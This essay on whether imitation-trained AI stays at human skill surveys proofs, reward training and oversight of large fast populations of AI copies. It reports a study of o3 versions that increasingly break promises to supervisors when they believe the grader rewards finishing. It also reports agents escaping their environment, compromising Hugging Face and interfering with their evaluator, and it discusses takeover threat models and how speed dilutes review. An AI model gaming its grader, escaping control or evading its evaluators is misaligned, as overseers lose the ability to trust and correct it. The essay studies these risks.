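Yudkowsky disputed the ceiling in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. Developers train language models to predict text, and he argued that predicting what somebody will write can take more intelligence than writing it. Anyone can multiply the primes 7,907 and 7,919 and write down the product, 62,615,533, followed by the two primes. A model reading that text sees the product first, so it has to factorise it to predict the primes. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to predict how the experiment turned out, which the researchers themselves may not have been able to do. A child who gets a sum wrong may know very little arithmetic, but predicting the child's wrong answer requires understanding both arithmetic and how the child thinks.

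On this view, the training task has no ceiling at the human level, because a model can keep improving its predictions long after it has passed every writer. Christiano agreed that a model close to perfect prediction would be far smarter than people, but he doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction is much evidence about models that are nowhere near it. Another example from the discussion was a game of rock–paper–scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but anyone can win a third of the games by guessing.

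Christiano also compared two ways a model can do useful thinking. A user who wants to know how a news story will end can ask the model to predict the ending, or ask it to write out how a person would reason about the story step by step. The direct prediction draws on patterns in the news that no person has noticed. The written reasoning works for the same reasons it works for people. Christiano thought copying human reasoning was more useful for most economically valuable jobs. If he was right, models could stay close to human skill at those jobs for some time, even though their training task doesn't limit them to human skill.

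One reader objected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn how people play, and that a program built to win would easily beat it. Another answered that the result depends on the order of the text. If each record lists the winner before the moves, a user can ask for a game that White wins and get the moves that tend to lead there. The effect on one choice is small. If White plays two openings equally often and wins 60% of games with the first and 40% with the second, a model asked for a White win picks the first opening 60% of the time, which raises White's chances from 50% to 52%. But the gain can recur with every move, which gives a model another way it could surpass the players it learned from.

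### Where the ceiling stands at the end of 2026

The leading developers now use both methods, training a model to predict text before they train it on results. The first stage makes the second practical. If a model trained on text solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a developer who runs 1,000 attempts will get about five successes to reinforce. A network that produced random text would almost never succeed. Once the model has some successes, developers can improve it without examples from a more skilled person, as long as they can tell which attempts were good.

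Mathematics has the best test of this kind, because a program can check a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its library of proofs declared "full confidence" in the result, in a statement quoted in Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale*. Alpöge had worked on the proof with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks. According to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, and Claude later came up with several surprising and crucial steps.

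The proof was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the leading AI systems superhuman at solving open problems, and reports that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, have solved dozens of these within a few months. In mid-2025, the big news had been that AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sheer quantity of work can explain some of these results. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. That is about a hundred years of continuous work for one agent. But in October the company released solutions to 372 more problems that had needed far less work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary use of OpenAI's best public service, or very roughly $100 to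 $1,000 per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't just searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company hasn't published which problems the model failed to solve. That list would be a good indication of where the model's skill ends and whether more attempts would help.

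Claude also settled a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company, said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude chose. He called the recent results an "AlphaGo Zero moment". The comparison fits Claude's strength, but AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, while Claude started from an enormous amount of human mathematics. Nobody can tell from the finished proofs how far imitation alone would have got. But the proofs make it hard to believe that systems trained on both imitation and results are limited to human skill. Mathematicians had 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so lack of time is unlikely to explain why they didn't.

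On ordinary paid work, AI agents still fall short of professionals more often than not. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. Claude models can thus exceed human skill on a famous theorem, match a freelancer on one project and fall short on the next.

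Part of the reason is probably that some work is easier for developers to score. A computer can check a proof without human judgement, so a model can practise on millions of them. A client has to judge whether a design is good, and may have trouble explaining why it isn't. Developers still depend heavily on human examples and ratings for such work, so the old worry about a ceiling still applies. Freelance projects also have many parts, and one bad part can spoil the whole project.

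Whether imitation limits AI to human skill, and whether speed and copies would make up for that limit, therefore depend on the kind of work. A developer who refused to train on results would be too far behind to compete in mathematics, and probably in much of programming. The same developer might be only slightly behind in work that nobody can score easily, where more copies and steadier work could well make up the difference. AI research needs both kinds of work, so a company whose systems write excellent code but choose poor experiments could benefit more from an imitator with a good researcher's judgement than from an even better coder.

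### Pleasing the grader

Outcome training also has a drawback that may not show up in a model's scores. The grader, the program that scores the model's attempts, can only approximate what the developers want. The model may learn to do what the developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as both lead to the same actions, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned.

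*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a piece of work.

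| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

More training made the model's honesty depend on what it believed the grader valued. The later version broke fewer promises than the earlier one when it believed the grader valued honesty, and more than twice as many when it believed the opposite.

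Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless preferences, such as which of two equivalent ways of writing a loop the grader liked. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to anything they read. Training a different model to cheat on tests also made it much more sensitive to the grader, raising the average shift in its behaviour from 33 to 86 points.

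These versions of o3 are old and had none of the safety training that a released model gets, and the size of the trend varied between tests. But the likely cause is general, because guessing what the grader will reward helps with nearly every graded task. Longer training on more varied tasks should therefore strengthen this habit. Safety training may not remove it, because a model that is good at guessing will behave well whenever it predicts that good behaviour will be rewarded.

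This may not look like a drawback to a company competing on benchmarks, since benchmarks have graders too. But a client with a freelance project has no grader whose scoring the model can learn, and may get work that only looks finished. An imitator trained only on demonstrations would have had no grader to satisfy. If its developers followed Christiano's fallback and rewarded it based on a rater's opinion of its imitations, however, it could learn to satisfy the rater instead.

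## Whether human-level skill makes a large, fast population safe

A developer who avoids outcome training gives up a lot of skill, mostly in exchange for safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) defend that trade, arguing that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Cohen had proposed the police force of imitations in 2019, and Hutter is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind.

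No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Imitation training makes systems harder to tell apart from people, so the better it works, the less likely this outcome should be. Systems trained on results lack this protection because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Cohen and Hutter therefore want regulators to restrict AI agents that plan over the long term without placing the same burden on imitators.

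Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments against their view. One comes from Yudkowsky, who pointed out in 2023 that a system able to simulate people pursuing goals must contain the ability to plan. The worry is that this inner planner would seek control over people, since that is useful for almost any goal. They reply that an imitator needs only the kind of planning people do, which is a bit lazy and stops far short of using every available resource. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. If an imitator works out how a person would order computers by email, its planning part produces a list of emails. These have no effect until the imitator sends them, which it does only if it predicts that the person would.

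Another argument comes from a short story by Gwern Branwen, in which an AI system decides that it is the superintelligence in a story and acts out the usual ending. Branwen considered this only plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator has little reason to believe this unless somebody deliberately starts such a story. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can describe a character taking over the world but doesn't know how to do it.

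### Unable or unwilling

Both the reply to Branwen and part of the main argument depend on what people can't do. When Vasco Grilo posted an early version of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the EA Forum in 2024, one reader objected that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to. History therefore gives no direct evidence of what a person would do with that ability. The reader agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they would be weak, and thought it unwise to rely on that weakness in the long run.

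Grilo answered that most people don't want that much power. Someone who suddenly received $10 million would have little reason to risk it for $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. The reader would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted the $10 trillion without other people's broad consent, if they could get and spend it. Neither had any data. They agreed that very few people would choose extinction, which is the narrower claim that Cohen and Hutter defend. That claim could still be true if imitators set up a lasting dictatorship.

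If AI systems that imitate people are safe mainly because they are weak, speed and copying undermine the argument for their safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) doubt that imitation would keep a system's abilities at the human level. An imitator could draw on more knowledge than any one person has, use fast search programs, and exchange information much faster than people can speak or write. They think its ability to replicate may alone be enough to take it past human capabilities.

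### From one imitator to a million

Cohen and Hutter's observation partly applies to groups, since no group has gained total control over humanity either. But nations have often conquered other nations and sometimes wiped out whole peoples, which no individual could have done alone. A faithful imitation of a nation would therefore be much less reassuring than a faithful imitation of one person.

Imitation training also compares each imitator's behavior only with its own demonstrator's. Nobody can check whether a million fast copies act like a million fast people, because there are no such people to compare them with. In the sepsis teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, copies of one model made worse choices together than the same model made alone, which is a small sign of the risk.

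The danger also depends on whom the developer copies. Suppose one person in a thousand would seriously misuse great power. Among copies of 10,000 different people, about ten would misuse it, and the rest could oppose them. If the developer instead copies one randomly chosen person 10,000 times, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the copies would misuse it and a 0.1% chance that they all would. Choosing the person carefully should reduce that risk, but the developer can observe candidates only while they have ordinary power.

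Commenters on Cohen's 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?* raised this problem at the time. One, shminux, thought people are reasonably benign only while they have little power over others, and that they quickly turn against other people in unusual circumstances, as do groups that gain power. Shminux expected a group of imitations to become a clique hostile to real humans. Another commenter pointed out that imitations would have to make plans in a world where they can copy themselves, think faster by adding computing power and never get a hug. No human demonstrator has lived like that, so the developers would have no examples to train on.

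Cohen gave several reasons for optimism when Dai raised similar concerns. He argued that a slightly inaccurate imitation of a person would still care at least a little about human life, because complete indifference would be an enormous error. The people in charge could reward the imitations for doing their jobs, and an imitation would have to be very unlike a person to rebel when everyone was fairly content. Even if imitations did end up in charge, they would pursue their goals as people do, lazily and with some common sense. Cohen compared controlling billions of them to governing a large human population, which he thought history had shown to be solvable. Dai doubted that anyone had found a very reliable solution, and worried that holding so much power would corrupt the humans in charge.

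Rewards and punishments also work best on workers who decide separately, because a worker who wouldn't rebel alone may do so if they expect everyone else to join in. Copies of one person can predict one another's decisions unusually well, so keeping each of them content may matter more than it does in a human workforce.

### Asking when unsure

An imitator could ask its demonstrator what to do in unfamiliar situations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a design that does this. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each possible action, and asks for help with the leftover probability.

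Suppose an imitator has two good explanations of how a lawyer decides whether to sign contracts. For a familiar kind of contract, one gives a 70% chance of signing and the other 60%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it signs 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time, and asks the lawyer the remaining 10% of the time. For an unfamiliar contract, one explanation might predict that the lawyer always signs and the other that the lawyer never does. The lower probability is then zero for both signing and refusing, so the imitator always asks.

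Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator acting instead. They also proved that the imitator's questions quickly become rarer. But a fast population could still ask many questions. A million copies that each make one decision per minute of their own time, at 100 times human speed, make 100 million decisions per calendar minute. If they asked about one decision in a million, people would have to answer 100 questions a minute, day and night. Each answer could teach all the copies at once, which would help unless their circumstances kept changing.

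Today's leading language models work differently. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as reinforcement-learning agents that developers keep close to a model trained only to predict. The developers reward good results but subtract a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, when the agent strays from the predictions. If the predictor assigned zero probability to a person taking some action, the agent's penalty for taking it would be infinite, as it was for the robot that stacked blocks too slowly. But in a new situation, a careful predictor assigns the action some probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the penalty for always taking the action is only $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, and a large enough reward can outweigh that.

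Replacing the ordinary predictor with the cautious imitator could solve this problem in theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a practical version, and that no developer has trained a leading language model on this principle. Their proof that the usual penalty can fail concerns an idealised predictor that no computer could run, so it doesn't show how often the penalty would fail with real models.

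### Almost human planning

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies best to an imitator that copies people accurately. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) worried about small errors in the copying. People plan, so a system that imitates them well will probably learn to plan too, but it may not plan in exactly the same way. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited distance ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, and the AI system learns to plan without that limit.

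For example, someone saving for retirement might plan to stop at $1 million, but the recordings end when they have $200,000. "Save until you have $1 million" and "save as much as you can" fit the recordings equally well, and the second goal is simpler. If the imitator learned the simpler goal, its mistake would appear only after it had more money than the demonstrator ever had.

Cohen replied that a good learner would soon reject the idea that a person was a ruthless superhuman planner, because such a planner would have behaved very differently. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was conclusive. He imagined a neural network that suddenly learns to plan and only later learns the limits people put on their plans. The network would be dangerous in between.

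In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter add that even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over a paper's wording, is nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success. If a small change to an imitator would make its predictions more accurate, they expect training to make that change. This argument is convincing where the recordings show the difference, but it doesn't help with the saver, because no recording shows what happens at $1 million.

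In the discussion of Krueger's post, one reader suggested using a second program that tries to distinguish the imitator from the person and can inspect the imitator's internal workings as it plans. Krueger doubted that a good enough program would be ready in time. He also acknowledged that an imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless. One imitator that saved too much money would be an oddity, but a million copies would share the mistake and could together own a large part of the economy.

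### Shared aims and cooperation

Karnofsky warns that human-level AI could overpower humanity through numbers alone if the copies have different goals from people and are willing to work together against humans. Because of these conditions, the warning contradicts Cohen and Hutter less than it seems to. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the hope that systems owned by rival companies and governments would keep one another in check, but he thinks this would not help if the systems sided with one another against people.

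Cohen and Hutter could accept all of this and still think that faithful imitators would be safe, because they wouldn't have such goals. The disagreement is therefore about whether training would give the copies aims that differ from people's, and whether the copies would then cooperate. Knowing how many copies there are, or that none is smarter than a person, doesn't answer either question.

Some recent evidence shows that groups of agents can do serious damage together without anyone asking them to. In August 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked systems nobody had told it to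 target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating it. But OpenAI trains its agents on results, so the incident is weak evidence about pure imitators.

A population whose members have no unusual aims could also be dangerous if it obeys its owner. Cohen's plan depends on people keeping control of an enormous number of imitations by watching everything they do and deciding what they learn. Cohen recognised that a dictator would want the same tools.

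### What speed does to supervision

Supervisors have to notice a problem before they can correct it, and speed makes this harder. If a population's output grows a hundredfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share they can check falls a hundredfold. If reviewers can read 2,000 randomly chosen pieces of work a day, and one piece in a thousand is seriously wrong, they will come across about two seriously wrong pieces a day on average, however many the population produces.

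| Pieces produced per day | Share reviewed | Bad pieces found | Bad pieces missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 998 |

The reviewers are equally busy in both cases and find the same number of problems, so they may not notice that anything has changed. They can still estimate how common mistakes are, because the accuracy of that estimate depends mainly on how many pieces they read. But random checks are much worse at catching a rare disaster. If a harmful project involves ten pieces of work, reviewers have an 89% chance of seeing at least one of them if they read 20% of everything, but only a 2% chance if they read 0.2%.

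Speed also gives people less time to react. If a supervisor reads a report every morning, each copy working at 100 times human speed will do more than three months of work between reports.

AI systems could do the checking as well. Suppose an automated checker reads all million pieces, catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, so that it flags about 950 bad pieces and 9,990 good ones. The human reviewers can read fewer than a fifth of the flagged pieces, so they must either rely on the checker for the rest or add another checker. The checker also misses fifty bad pieces every day. If it imitates the same person as the workers, those fifty are likely to contain the mistakes that this person would overlook.

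AI companies already face a mild version of this problem. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its engineers' code output has grown eightfold, so if people there read only as much code as before, they now read an eighth of it. Anthropic warns that monitoring will become much more important if AI systems can build their own successors.

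### Slowing down on purpose

Some people in the industry now treat the pace of development as a hazard in itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

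Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a more specific proposal that Amodei made on 30 November, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. He called this a speed limit that would keep humans in the loop. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar finds the proposal too weak and wants Congress to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

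The wait would matter more as research got faster. Suppose a company uses each new model to build the next, which takes 180 days. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 270 days, slowing progress to two-thirds of its original speed. If AI cut the work to 10 days, the same wait would stretch the cycle to 100 days, slowing progress to a tenth of its speed without the wait. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

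David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit large companies at the expense of smaller competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would use up all the revenue of a company with $5 million. This is a good objection to requiring the same audits of everybody, but a weaker one to the wait, which would apply to powerful new models that companies use to build stronger ones. Safety advocates also point out that small models carry risks too, especially if people can download and customise them.

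The wait would slow the growth of skill but not limit the number of copies. A memo that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day also focuses on skill, proposing shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. If Karnofsky is right that numbers alone can be dangerous, both proposals are incomplete, because a company could follow them and still run a hundred times as many copies of a model it already has.
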